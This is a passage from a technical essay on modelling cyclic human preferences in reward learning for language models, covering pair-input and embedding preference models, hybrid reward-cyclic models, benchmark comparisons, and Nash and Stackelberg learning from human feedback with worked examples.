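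Removing cycles can also improve decisions. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, had model judges compare ten responses to each question and choose the best. Before choosing, their method removes all cycles by deleting preferences with as little total weight as possible. Across five benchmarks, this raised the average score of the chosen responses by 0.9 to 2.0 points for each of four judges. When three small judges pooled their preferences, the score rose from 54.9 to 56.1.

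Most of these benchmarks test mathematics, programming or other questions with a correct answer, so a cycle there must contain a mistake. AlpacaEval has open-ended prompts, and the gains on it ranged from 0.1 to 2.2 points. But it compares responses only with a single baseline, so it could not show any benefit from preserving a cycle. The reported gains may also overstate the method's benefit. Hu and colleagues rank responses by how many others they beat, directly or through a chain of preferences, and all the responses in a cycle tie on that count. If the version without deletion used the same count, it had no good way to choose among them. Their proof that the method recovers the right ranking assumes that a ranking exists and that each judge is right more often than not.

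Another reason to use scalar rewards is that firm cycles are rare in model judges' verdicts. Scoring also takes fewer evaluations than comparing every pair: ten instead of 45 for ten responses. And if cycles occur mostly among responses of similar quality, as in the gourmet example, choosing the wrong one does little harm.

The defence is weaker for majority cycles, which are not mistakes. Still, ranking by average win rate is a reasonable way to choose a single response, and a scalar model does this when labelers have compared all pairs equally often. Otherwise, the ranking also depends on how often they compared each pair, which nobody intended.

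A developer can remove that influence without giving up scalar rewards if the dataset contains complete triads. Labelers can compare all three pairs equally often, or training can weight the labels as if they had. In the example with 250 labels, counting each comparison of C and A twice would make the three rewards equal again, so the rewards would no longer train the policy to produce A rather than C.

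## Preference models that can represent cycles

The most direct way to represent cycles is to replace the scalar reward model with one that takes both responses as input together, as Munos and colleagues did. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) describes how to train such a model by maximizing the probability it assigns to the recorded choices, as is done for a reward model. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the model would output the true probability that raters prefer one response to the other, for every pair.

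Such a *pair-input* model does not constrain how its predictions for the three pairs in a triad relate, so it can represent any cycle as easily as a ranking. For example, it can give A a 67% chance of beating B, B a 67% chance of beating C, and C a 67% chance of beating A.

Developers usually build a pair-input model from a language model. Munos and colleagues used a template to prompt the language model as an expert rater, gave it a text with two summaries, and asked which was better. They used the raw output for one chosen token as the preference score. Another design joins the prompt and both responses into one sequence and puts a classifier at the end. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* criticises such choices as ad hoc.

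A bigger problem is position bias, which pair-input models share with model judges. Shuffling the responses during training reduces it, but according to *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, the output remains highly asymmetric. Averaging over both orders gives a consistent answer but doubles the number of evaluations.

That number grows with the square of the number of responses. A hundred responses form 4,950 pairs. Evaluating each pair in both orders takes 9,900 evaluations, while a scalar reward model needs only 100.

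### One arrow per response

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proposes the General Preference embedding Model, or *embedding model* for short. Like a scalar reward model, it processes each response separately, but it returns a vector instead of one number. In the smallest version, the vector has two coordinates, so it is an arrow in a plane.

To compare A with B, the model rotates A's arrow 90 degrees anticlockwise and takes the inner product with B's arrow. If $v_A=(a_1,a_2)$ and $v_B=(b_1,b_2)$, the score is

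$$s(A\succ B)=\langle R\,v_A,\,v_B\rangle=a_1b_2-a_2b_1,\qquad R=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The logistic function turns this score into the chance that a rater prefers A, just as it does with a difference in rewards.

If the arrows for A and B have length 1 and directions $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the score equals $\sin(\beta-\alpha)$. So A beats B when B's arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from A's, and the margin is largest at a quarter turn.

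Suppose A points to 0 degrees, B to 120 and C to 240. B is then 120 degrees anticlockwise from A, C from B, and A from C. All three scores are $\sin 120^\circ\approx0.866$, so A has a 70% chance of beating B, B has the same chance of beating C, and C has the same chance of beating A. If all the arrows instead lie within one half of the circle, the preferences form a ranking, because each response is favoured over every response further anticlockwise in that half.

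Swapping two responses changes only the sign of the score, so their chances of being preferred always add up to 100% and don't depend on display order. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proves that any operator that produces this sign change and preserves the length of every vector is the same rotation, up to a choice of axes.

The embedding model also takes little compute to run. To compare every pair among 100 responses, the network runs once per response, and each of the 4,950 comparisons then takes only a few multiplications.

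*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) traces the mathematics of preference models that can represent cycles to the decision theorist Peter Fishburn. In the early 1980s, Fishburn generalised von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory with an antisymmetric function of two options, which allows cycles.

### Several planes and a scale for each prompt

The full model uses $k$ planes, and therefore $2k$ coordinates per response. It adds up the scores from all the planes:

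$$s(A\succ B\mid x)=\sum_{l=1}^{k}\lambda_l(x)\,\big(a_{l1}b_{l2}-a_{l2}b_{l1}\big)$$

Each scale $\lambda_l(x)$ is zero or positive and depends only on the prompt. The model fixes the length of each response's whole vector at 1, so without a scale no score could exceed 1 and no preference could be stronger than 73%. A scale of 5 raises the scores in the 120-degree example to 4.33 and the chances to about 99%. A scale of 0.8 gives chances of two thirds, which exactly fits the majority cycle over the seasons responses. During training, the model also divides every score by 0.1, which makes it easy to predict preferences confidently.

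*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* suggests that different planes may capture different attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness and style, and that the scales adjust how much each one matters for a given prompt. Umer and colleagues trained a model with three planes and associate them roughly with helpfulness against verbosity, accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness. These labels are interpretations, since the training data include only which response won.

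If each plane did correspond to an attribute, the model would be close to Tversky's additive difference model. Suppose the arrows in each plane stay within a quarter turn of one another, so that each plane on its own ranks the responses. The sine then plays the part of the difference function, and it is not linear. Take three planes with equal scales and these differences in angle, where a positive number favours the response named first:

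| Difference | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | 40° | 40° | −80° |
| B minus C | 40° | −80° | 40° |
| C minus A | −80° | 40° | 40° |

Each row adds up to $2\sin40^\circ-\sin80^\circ\approx0.30$, so the preferences form a cycle from A to B to C and back to A, even though no single plane contains a cycle. If each response's vector has the same length in all three planes, a scale of 5 makes each preference about 62%. The embedding model can therefore represent cycles that arise when a rater weighs several attributes against one another.

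The model can also represent an ordinary reward model. If the arrow for each response is $(r(A),1)$, where $r(A)$ is its reward, the score becomes $r(A)-r(B)$, as in the Bradley-Terry model. These arrows differ in length. Arrows of length 1 can approximate this score closely, but they need a large scale and small angles between them, because the sine of a small angle is almost equal to the angle. With a scale of 100 and neighbouring arrows 0.01 radians apart, neighbouring responses have a score of 1.0000 and responses two steps apart have a score of 1.9999.

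### How much the embedding model can express

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proves that suitable vectors exist for any set of antisymmetric scores between $n$ responses. The proof constructs them directly. Let $P_{ij}$ be the required score of response $i$ over response $j$, and give the model one plane per response. In plane $l$, response $i$ has the coordinates

$$\Big(\tfrac12P_{il},\;1\Big)\ \text{if } i=l,\qquad \Big(\tfrac12P_{il},\;0\Big)\ \text{otherwise}$$

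When the model compares $i$ with $j$, only planes $i$ and $j$ contribute. Plane $j$ adds $\tfrac12P_{ij}$. Plane $i$ adds $-\tfrac12P_{ji}$, which equals $\tfrac12P_{ij}$ because the scores are antisymmetric. The total is $P_{ij}$, as required.

This construction uses more planes than necessary. A second theorem shows that half as many are enough for an even number of responses, and a single plane can fit any triad if the arrows can differ in length. But the number of planes still has to grow with the number of responses, and the models in the experiments had only one to four. The theorem also doesn't show whether a network can learn the right vectors from the text of the responses.

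### How the test cycles were made

The clearest evidence that the embedding model can learn cycles comes from the four artificial datasets on which Bradley-Terry models predicted only 50.0% to 62.9% of preferences correctly. With the same 2-billion-parameter base, the embedding model predicted 100% correctly on all four.

To create the datasets, the researchers started with UltraFeedback, which rates each response separately on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for sets of three responses to the same prompt whose ratings would produce a cycle if different attributes decided different pairs. In their example, A beats B because it is more honest, B beats C because it is more helpful, and C beats A because it is more honest. Honesty alone would rank the responses C, A, B, so the cycle exists only because B and C were compared on helpfulness instead.

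The same ratings can support cycles in both directions. In the earlier table of scores from 1 to 3, A beats B on accuracy, B beats C on completeness, and C beats A on clarity. But B also beats A on completeness, C beats B on clarity, and A beats C on accuracy. Whoever assigns an attribute to each pair therefore chooses the direction of the cycle. A rater like the one in the seasons example might switch attributes in a similar way, but these labels don't show that any rater did.

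The datasets were also small, with 216 to 363 items each, and training went through them 50 times. The test used different comparison pairs from the same datasets, so a perfect score is weak evidence about new prompts. It does show that a network can find vectors that fit cycles.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* also argues that cycles can occur without a change of criteria. One of its examples is a question about the history of the Mississippi Arts Center:

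| Response | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: mixes up several institutions | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3.50 |
| B: gets important facts wrong | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3.25 |
| C: describes a different museum | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4.25 |

The paper argues that A should beat B because A is more accurate, that some evaluators would prefer B to C because B at least discusses the right institution, and that others would prefer C to A because C is thorough. But nobody collected these preferences, and the argument relies on different evaluators for different pairs. The ratings don't support the cycle either, since C has the highest average and beats both A and B on more attributes than it loses on. B is also rated higher than A for truthfulness, although the paper gives accuracy as the reason to prefer A.

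### Placing a clear winner above a cycle

Suppose someone adds a fourth response about the seasons, D, which is accurate, complete and clear. Raters would prefer D to A, B and C, even if their preferences among those three form a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* argues that the embedding model cannot always represent such a winner.

With one plane, D can never beat every response in a cycle. D beats only the responses whose arrows lie within half a turn anticlockwise from its own, and the arrows in a cycle never all fit within half a circle.

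Two planes are enough to represent a cycle among A, B and C and a fourth response, D, that usually beats all three. In the first plane, A, B and C point in directions 120 degrees apart, with length 0.71 instead of 1. In the second plane, all three point the same way, also with length 0.71. D has length 0 in the first plane and length 1 in the second, where it points a quarter turn clockwise from the others. The scores around the cycle are 0.43, and D's score against each of the other responses is 0.71. With a scale of 5, each response in the cycle has about a 90% chance of beating the next, and D has a 97% chance of beating any of the three.

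The paper also states a more ambitious theorem, that for any fixed number of planes there is a cycle for which no candidate can beat every member. The proof spaces the cycle's members evenly around a circle and makes each member's direction the same in every plane. A candidate's scores against the members then follow a sine wave around the cycle, which averages zero. If the cycle is long enough, the candidate cannot beat every member.

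But this proof fixes the vectors of the cycle's members in advance. The same preferences also fit the two-plane arrangement just described, which works for an evenly spaced cycle of any length. The proof therefore shows that some arrangements can't include a winner, but it doesn't show that there is a cycle for which every arrangement fails. This limit could still matter in training, because a model that had learned one of these arrangements would have to move all the cycle's vectors to add a winner.

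With any fixed number of planes, a model cannot represent some patterns of preference once there are enough responses, whether or not there is a clear winner. This is because the number of coordinates grows in proportion to the number of responses, while the number of pairs grows with the square of that number.

### Adding a reward to the cyclic score

The proposed solution, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, adds a scalar reward to the embedding model's score:

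$$s(A\succ B)=\underbrace{r(A)-r(B)}_{\text{ranking part}}+\underbrace{v_A^{\top}Wv_B}_{\text{cyclic part}}$$

Here $W$ is an antisymmetric matrix, so swapping A and B again reverses the sign. Because the vectors have length 1, the cyclic part has a maximum for each prompt. A response whose reward exceeds every other response's by more than this maximum beats them all, however complicated the cycle among them. The implementation limits rewards to a fixed range, so this holds only if that range allows a large enough lead.

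The hybrid model is a restricted embedding model with one extra plane, in which the arrow for each response $A$ is $(r(A),c)$ for some constant $c$. A larger embedding model with arrows of any length can therefore represent everything the hybrid model can. But the hybrid model represents the ranking separately, which may make the ranking easier to learn.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* tested this with more artificial data from UltraFeedback. Each prompt had three responses in a cycle and a fourth that beat them all on the selected attributes, so three of the six pairs included this winner. Accuracy first rose from 50% to about 75%, as expected if a model learns to recognise the winner but still guesses within the cycle. It then rose towards 100% as the model learned the cycle.

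The hybrid model learned the winner faster than an embedding model with two planes and finished with higher accuracy. An embedding model with one plane failed to learn the cycle. Two planes can represent a winner above a cycle, so the hybrid must have outperformed the two-plane model because it learns more easily, not because it is more expressive. The labels again came from switching attributes between pairs, not from raters with cyclic preferences.

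The hybrid model separates rankings from cycles, as HodgeRank does, only if the vectors in its cyclic part average to zero. In one trained model, the average vector was about (0.13, −0.51), with a length of 0.53. That length would be 0 if the vectors were spread evenly around the circle and 1 if they were identical. Some responses therefore had an advantage over the average response in the part that was supposed to be purely cyclic, so a developer cannot use the size of that part to measure how cyclic people's preferences are.

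### Results on reward benchmarks

Both papers also trained their models on about 80,000 ordinary preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench. Each item in this benchmark has a better and a worse response, and the model must prefer the better one. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* retrained the earlier models for its own comparison and added RewardBench 2, where a model must find the best of four responses. All the scores below are averages across subject areas, in percent:

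| Base | Model | Outputs per response | RewardBench, first study | RewardBench, second study | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Bradley-Terry | 1 | 74.85 | 79.76 | 55.93 |
| 2B | Embedding | 2 | 80.33 | 80.99 | 55.32 |
| 2B | Embedding | 4 | 80.43 | 80.79 | 56.40 |
| 2B | Embedding | 6 | 82.29 | – | – |
| 2B | Hybrid | 2+1 | – | 82.20 | 57.63 |
| 2B | Hybrid | 4+1 | – | 81.78 | 57.12 |
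| 8B | Bradley-Terry | 1 | 90.56 | 90.46 | 70.10 |
| 8B | Embedding | 2 | 91.37 | 91.14 | 70.08 |
| 8B | Embedding | 4 | 91.60 | 91.08 | 69.69 |
| 8B | Embedding | 8 | 91.90 | – | – |
| 8B | Hybrid | 2+1 | – | 91.84 | 70.95 |
| 8B | Hybrid | 4+1 | – | 91.99 | 70.67 |

The embedding model's largest gain over Bradley-Terry in the table, 7.4 points with the 2B base (82.29 against 74.85), fell to 1.2 points when the second study retrained the models. The embedding model's scores hardly changed, while the Bradley-Terry score rose by almost five points. One possible reason is that the second study divided every model's scores by 0.1 during training, while the first lists this setting only for the embedding model. With the 8B base, the embedding model's lead was small in both studies.

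On RewardBench 2, the embedding model did no better than Bradley-Terry overall, beating it in one of four comparisons, by half a point. The hybrid model beat Bradley-Terry in all four, by 0.6 to 1.7 points. With the 8B base, the smaller hybrid gained almost four points on both factuality and focus, but lost more than four on mathematics.

The paper emphasizes the results on "Ties", a set of questions with several equally good answers. With the 8B base, the hybrid scored 74.51%, compared with 73.53% for the best of the other models. These percentages fit a set of 102 questions, so the hybrid led by one question, as it also did with the 2B base.

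Other design choices changed the results by similar amounts. The first study tested embedding models with and without the prompt-dependent scale and the fixed vector length. The 16 versions with the 8B base scored between 90.18 and 91.90, and three scored lower than Bradley-Terry. In the second study, removing one component from the hybrid improved its average on RewardBench 2 in three of 12 cases. The best version with the 8B base had no fixed vector length and scored 71.25, higher than either of the complete models in the table.

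### Cycles or extra capacity

These benchmarks have correct answers, so a model with one score per response could in principle get every item right. The ability to represent cycles therefore cannot directly explain a higher score, but it might help indirectly if the training labels contain cycles. As Xing's example showed, the cyclic part of raters' preferences can make a scalar model rank two responses in the wrong order. A model that can represent that part separately might learn a better ranking. This explanation is reasonable, but neither paper measured how common cycles are in the training data.

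Extra capacity is at least as plausible an explanation. The embedding model has more outputs, a limit on its scores within each prompt and a scale that varies between prompts. Any of these could improve training even if every rater had a consistent ranking. Umer and colleagues found that models trained to write better responses gained much more from three planes than from one. One plane can represent a cycle, so cycles alone don't explain the larger gain. Umer and colleagues attribute it to having several dimensions of quality.

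For a model with one plane, a developer could separate the two explanations by forcing the second coordinate of every arrow to be positive, which confines the arrows to half a circle. The model would keep its two outputs, its fixed vector length and its scale, but it could no longer represent a cycle. If it did just as well on the benchmarks, the gain could not come from cycles. This control would not work for a model with several planes, because the sum across planes can produce cycles even when each plane contains only a ranking.

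A model can predict preferences better than Bradley-Terry even when there are no cycles. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture of rankings to people's and language models' answers about whom a runaway car should hit. They found three rankings behind the human answers. The most common, with 59% of the weight, placed children and pregnant women above executives and criminals. Another, with 26%, placed doctors and executives above children and pregnant women. The third had the remaining 15%. If people followed these rankings without error, every majority vote would match the first ranking, so there would be no cycles, even though a single ranking would describe the answers poorly.

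A mixture of rankings can also represent majority cycles, but only if the probabilities that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A add up to at most 2, as the triangle inequality requires. In the 120-degree example with a scale of 5, they add up to 2.96, so a mixture can't represent that cycle. A mixture is a natural choice when cycles come from disagreement between people who each have a consistent ranking. A steady cycle within one person requires a pair-input model or something like the embedding model.

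The missing experiment would test the models on triads that real raters have judged. After training on some prompts, the models would predict all three preferences for each triad on new prompts, with a scalar model of similar capacity as the baseline. If the embedding model predicted cycles where raters then repeatedly produced them, and the scalar model was less accurate on those triads, the embedding model's advantage would come from representing cycles. If the embedding model was more accurate only on triads that raters ranked consistently, a better-designed scalar model might do just as well.

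## Nash learning from human feedback as a game between policies

A preference model can represent a cycle, but a developer still has to decide what the language model should write when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Munos and colleagues propose a game between two policies. Each writes a response to the same prompt, and the preference model estimates how likely each response is to win. The developer looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In such a cycle, only a policy that varies its responses can meet this condition.

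### The objective and why it has a solution

The chance that policy $\pi$ beats policy $\pi'$ is an average over prompts and over the responses that the two policies write:

$$P(\pi\succ\pi')=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x),\;y'\sim\pi'(\cdot\mid x)}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big]$$

Nash learning looks for the policy that does best against its most dangerous opponent:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

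No policy can guarantee itself a win rate above one half, because its opponent could be an exact copy. Some policy does guarantee one half. The win rate is linear in each policy's probabilities, and John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in games of this kind it makes no difference which player chooses first. Let $v$ be the highest win rate that the first player can guarantee. The second player faces the same game and can also guarantee $v$, which holds the first player to $1-v$. By von Neumann's theorem, $v=1-v$, so $v=1/2$. If both players use a policy that guarantees one half, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

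In theory a policy can treat every prompt separately, so the game splits into one small game per prompt. (A real network uses the same parameters for all prompts and can only approximate this.)

### An equilibrium worked by hand

Suppose raters prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 70% of the time and C to A 60% of the time. The *margin* of a preference is the share of raters on one side minus the share on the other, so the three margins are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the probabilities with which a policy writes A, B and C. If no response is to have an advantage over this policy, the average margin of each response against it must be zero:

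$$0.8\,b-0.2\,c=0,\qquad 0.4\,c-0.8\,a=0,\qquad 0.2\,a-0.4\,b=0$$

Hence $a=2b$ and $c=4b$. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the policy writes A with probability 2/7, B with 1/7 and C with 4/7, or about 0.286, 0.143 and 0.571. The win rates against this policy confirm the result:

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% | 40% | 0.143 + 0.129 + 0.229 = 50% |
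| B | 10% | 50% | 70% | 0.029 + 0.071 + 0.400 = 50% |
| C | 60% | 30% | 50% | 0.171 + 0.043 + 0.286 = 50% |

Every other policy is some mixture of A, B and C, so it also wins exactly half the time.

In any cycle of three, the probability of a response is proportional to the margin between the other two. C is the most common response here because A beats B so heavily. If A improved until it beat B every time, A's probability would fall from 29% to 25%, and C's would rise to 62.5%. B would lose to A more often, so the policy would have to write C more often to bring B's win rate back to one half.

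If labelers compare all pairs equally often, a scalar reward model instead ranks responses by average win rate, which is 65% for A, 45% for C and 40% for B. Without a penalty, the trained policy would always write A, and an opponent could beat it 60% of the time by always writing C. Unlike the scalar ranking, the equilibrium does not depend on how often labelers compared each pair, as long as the preference model is accurate. For the 250 labels that put A on top under a scalar reward, all the margins are 1, so each response has an equilibrium probability of one third.

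### The penalty for leaving the reference policy

In practice, Munos and colleagues also penalize both players for moving away from the reference policy:

$$P_\beta(\pi\succ\pi')=P(\pi\succ\pi')-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Their main reason is that the preference model is more accurate for responses like those the reference policy writes. They prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, write it in a form equivalent to

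$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{P(y\succ\pi^*\mid x)/\beta}$$

This is the formula for the best policy under a scalar reward, except that a response's reward is its chance of beating the policy itself. The policy appears on both sides of the formula, so a developer has to search for it step by step.

If the reference policy writes A, B and C equally often, the formula gives these probabilities:

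| Penalty $\beta$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.6% | 30.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.1 | 43.4% | 14.8% | 41.8% |
| 0.01 | 30.6% | 13.4% | 56.0% |
| none | 28.6% | 14.3% | 57.1% |

A heavy penalty keeps both players close to the reference policy, so A does best because of its high average win rate. C overtakes A only when the penalty is light enough for an opponent to exploit a policy that relies on A.

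The penalty also weakens the guarantee. From the definition of the penalized game, no policy can beat $\pi^*$ more than

$$\tfrac12+\beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

of the time. A policy that strays further from the reference than $\pi^*$ does can therefore have the upper hand. With $\beta=0.1$, always writing A beats the equilibrium policy 51.7% of the time.

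### Maximal lotteries and the von Neumann winner

The solution is older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace it to Germain Kreweras, who introduced it as a way to settle elections, and to Peter Fishburn, who developed the theory. Voting theorists call it a *maximal lottery*, which is a set of probabilities for the candidates that no other set beats by a majority on average. Others rediscovered it independently. Dudík and colleagues named it the *von Neumann winner* in 2015, in work on algorithms that learn by repeatedly comparing two options and adapt their choice to the context. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves that an objective of the same form as Nash learning, adjusted for indifferent raters, yields the maximal lottery over all texts up to a given length.

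Voting theorists have shown that maximal lotteries have several attractive properties, one of which is that adding exact copies of a candidate doesn't change the other candidates' probabilities. Suppose the dataset for the worked example contains three copies of C. In the equilibrium, the copies share the 57% that C had before. Under a scalar reward with equally many comparisons of each pair, the copies change the winner. B now has the highest average win rate, at 55% to A's 52.5%, because B beats C and is compared with it three times as often as before.

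This protection is of limited use for language models, because their responses are more often paraphrases than exact copies. Halpern and colleagues warn that even an extremely close paraphrase can change the lottery. For example, if C′ does exactly as well as C against A and B but beats C 51% of the time, C′ gets the whole 57% probability and C gets none. The user would hardly notice that change, but the total probability for a group of paraphrases can also change.

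Halpern and colleagues also report a guarantee about *welfare*, the average reward that a policy gives to raters. They assume that each rater has a private reward between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses between responses by a Bradley-Terry model. In this model, a parameter $\eta$ multiplies the differences in reward, so raters choose the response they like better more reliably when $\eta$ is larger. In the worst case, the best policy achieves about $\eta/2$ times the welfare of the maximal lottery when $\eta$ is large. No method can improve on this ratio if each rater contributes only one comparison. For scalar rewards, the worst-case ratio is at least about $\eta$ and may grow as fast as $\eta^2$. These bounds are a good argument for Nash learning when raters disagree, but they cover only the worst case. They also don't apply to raters whose own preferences are cyclic, because each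 rater is assumed to have a scalar reward.

### When one response takes all the probability

If we add a response D that beats A, B and C by only 51% to 49% each, a policy that always writes D wins at least half the time against any policy. Any policy that sometimes writes another response loses to D more than half the time, so it cannot be an equilibrium. The equilibrium policy therefore always writes D, even though D's majorities are tiny and A, B and C still form a cycle.

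*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that, when preferences have no exact ties, the equilibrium depends on whether one response beats all others. If one does, the only equilibrium always gives that response. If none does, every equilibrium mixes at least three responses, because with only two, always giving the better one would do better than mixing them.

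The paper also splits the responses into groups so that every member of a higher group beats every member of a lower one. Each group is either a single response or a set linked by a cycle. The paper shows that only members of the top group can have positive probability in the equilibrium, though some of them may have none. Suppose D still beats A and B 51% of the time but now beats C only 49% of the time. D belongs to the top group with A, B and C because it loses to C but beats A. Yet D wins only 49.9% of the time against the equilibrium for A, B and C, so that equilibrium remains, and D's probability falls from 100% to 0% after a drop of two percentage points in its win rate against C.

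Munos and colleagues present stability as an advantage of the equilibrium. In their example, three groups of raters each make up about a third of the population. When one group grows from slightly below a third to slightly above it, the policy that maximizes a scalar reward switches from always giving one response to always giving another, while the equilibrium probabilities barely change. The example with D shows that the equilibrium is not always this stable. The penalty smooths out such jumps, which is a reason to keep it even with a perfect preference model.

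*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility* examines how often an equilibrium must mix responses. It proves that with a fixed number of raters who rank the responses at random, the chance that one response beats all others approaches zero as the number of responses grows. With three raters, that chance falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ responses. The result still holds if some responses are more popular than others, as long as their popularity differs by no more than a fixed factor. The paper concludes that Nash learning will usually preserve a variety of responses.

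That conclusion is less certain for real prompts. In Zhu and colleagues' study of designers, the majority preferences ranked all four images consistently on 88% of prompts, so the equilibrium would have been a single image on at least that many. A language model can write far more than four responses to a prompt, so one response is less likely to beat all the others. But if many of the best responses are paraphrases of one another, the equilibrium could be a mix of wordings that don't differ in substance.

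### Changing the payoff

The win rate isn't the only possible payoff for the game. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, replace each preference $p$ with a payoff $\Psi(p)$ and ask which functions keep the desirable properties. To guarantee that a response that beats all others takes all the probability, it is necessary and sufficient that

$$\Psi(p)\ge\Psi(\tfrac12)\ \text{ for } p\ge\tfrac12,\qquad \Psi(p)<\Psi(\tfrac12)\ \text{ for } p<\tfrac12$$

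A payoff $\Psi$ that is continuous at one half keeps all the probability within the top group only if it also satisfies $\Psi(p)+\Psi(1-p)=2\Psi(\tfrac12)$. This means that swapping the two responses only reverses the sign of the payoff, measured from $\Psi(\tfrac12)$, so the game treats both players alike.

Many functions qualify, including the log odds, and they lead to different mixtures. With log odds as the payoff, the worked example gives A 24.6%, B 11.8% and C 63.7%. If the payoff records only which response in each pair the majority prefers, each response gets a third. The set of responses that can appear therefore doesn't depend on the choice of payoff, but their exact probabilities partly do. The mixture from the raw win rate has the advantage of being easy to interpret, because no policy beats it more than half the time.

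The conditions matter in practice because errors in a preference model act like a change of payoff. Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use, including the one that Munos and colleagues trained, do not guarantee that the chances of A over B and of B over A add up to 1. Suppose each response in a cycle of three beats the next 60% of the time, but when the losing response comes first, the preference model gives it a 20% chance instead of 40%. A fourth response loses to all three, and the model correctly gives it a 49% chance against each. If the policy's response always comes first, a policy that mixes the three evenly has an average payoff of 43% against the same mixture. The game's solution is then to write the fourth response every time, although it loses to all the others. Averaging the preference model over both orders prevents this, and so does using an embedding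 model.

### What a mixture does for the people who disagree

The guarantee applies to the policy, not to the individual response a user receives. In the worked example, most raters prefer some other response to whichever one the policy draws: C to A, A to B, or B to C. A rival who saw the response before choosing its own could beat it 70% of the time on average.

If the cycle comes from disagreement between people with consistent rankings, the mixed equilibrium has a reasonable interpretation, since no single response can satisfy everyone and a mixture gives each group its favourite some of the time. But the shares are not proportional to the size of the groups. Suppose 40% of raters rank the responses A, B, C, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 25% rank them C, A, B. The equilibrium gives A 50%, B 20% and C 30%, so the smallest group sees its favourite more often than the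 middle one does. If any group has more than half of the raters, the equilibrium always gives that group's favourite. Nash learning therefore preserves minority preferences only where no response has a majority over every other.

Shi and colleagues show that a better payoff cannot fix this. One possible goal is a policy that matches people's preferences, for example by producing two responses with probabilities of 60% and 40% when raters split that way. They prove that no smooth and learnable payoff based on pairwise preferences can guarantee a unique equilibrium equal to such a policy, even if the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

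When one person's own preferences are cyclic, there are no groups to take turns getting the response they prefer. Whatever that person receives, even by random draw, they would rather have had something else. If the cycle arises because the three responses are nearly equal in value, as Bar-Hillel and Margalit suggest for people who count attributes, the mixture does no harm, but always giving the same response wouldn't either. If the person's ranking changes from day to day, a random draw will match it only by luck.

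The preference model pools all these cases. In the worked example, the three preferences add up to 2.2. The total could be at most 2 if every rater ranked the responses consistently, so disagreement between raters cannot be the only explanation. If nobody made mistakes, at least a fifth of the raters must have cyclic preferences. For example, 40% of raters could rank the responses A > B > C, 10% B > C > A, and 30% C > A > B, while the other 20% prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The equilibrium depends only on the three pairwise preferences, so it would be the same for any other population that produced them.

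Horwitz and colleagues object that averages hide polarizing responses and rare disasters. A response that some people love and others hate can have the same win rate as one that nearly everyone finds acceptable. The objection about polarizing responses applies directly to the equilibrium. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility* gives an example with five raters. Three rank the responses C, A, B, and two rank them A, B, C. C beats both others by three votes to two, so Nash learning always gives C, although two of the five raters put it last. A scalar reward would favour A, which everyone ranks first or second. These preferences contain no cycle, and the majority winner is not obviously the better choice.

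The second part is weaker for a single prompt, because a disastrous response would lose to almost any other and an ideal equilibrium would never include it. It is more serious for a real network, which might write disastrous responses to a few prompts and still win on average. Horwitz and colleagues propose replacing the average with a measure that gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

### Letting a second policy reply

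Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that random output is undesirable where people need consistent and reliable answers. In their version of the game, the players take turns. The *Leader* writes a response, and the *Follower* sees it and writes one that raters should prefer. Without penalties, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\omega}\;\mathbb{E}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big]$$

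where the average runs over prompts $x$, responses $y$ from the Leader's policy $\pi$, and replies $y'$ from the Follower's policy $\omega$, which depends on both $x$ and $y$. Since the Follower sees the actual response, the Leader gains nothing by being unpredictable. Its best choice is the response that loses least to its strongest rival:

| Leader's response | Follower's best reply | Chance that the Leader's response wins |
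|---|---|---|
| A | C | 40% |
| B | A | 10% |
| C | B | 30% |

In the worked example, the Leader therefore always writes A, and the Follower replies with C. If the user keeps asking, the Follower improves on C with B, and then on B with A.

A is better than the Nash mixture against a rival who sees the response before choosing, because A loses 60% of the time and a response drawn from the mixture loses 70%. The mixture is better if the rival must choose in advance, because it then loses only half the time. A chatbot answering a user faces neither rival, so the choice between A and the mixture depends on what the user can do next.

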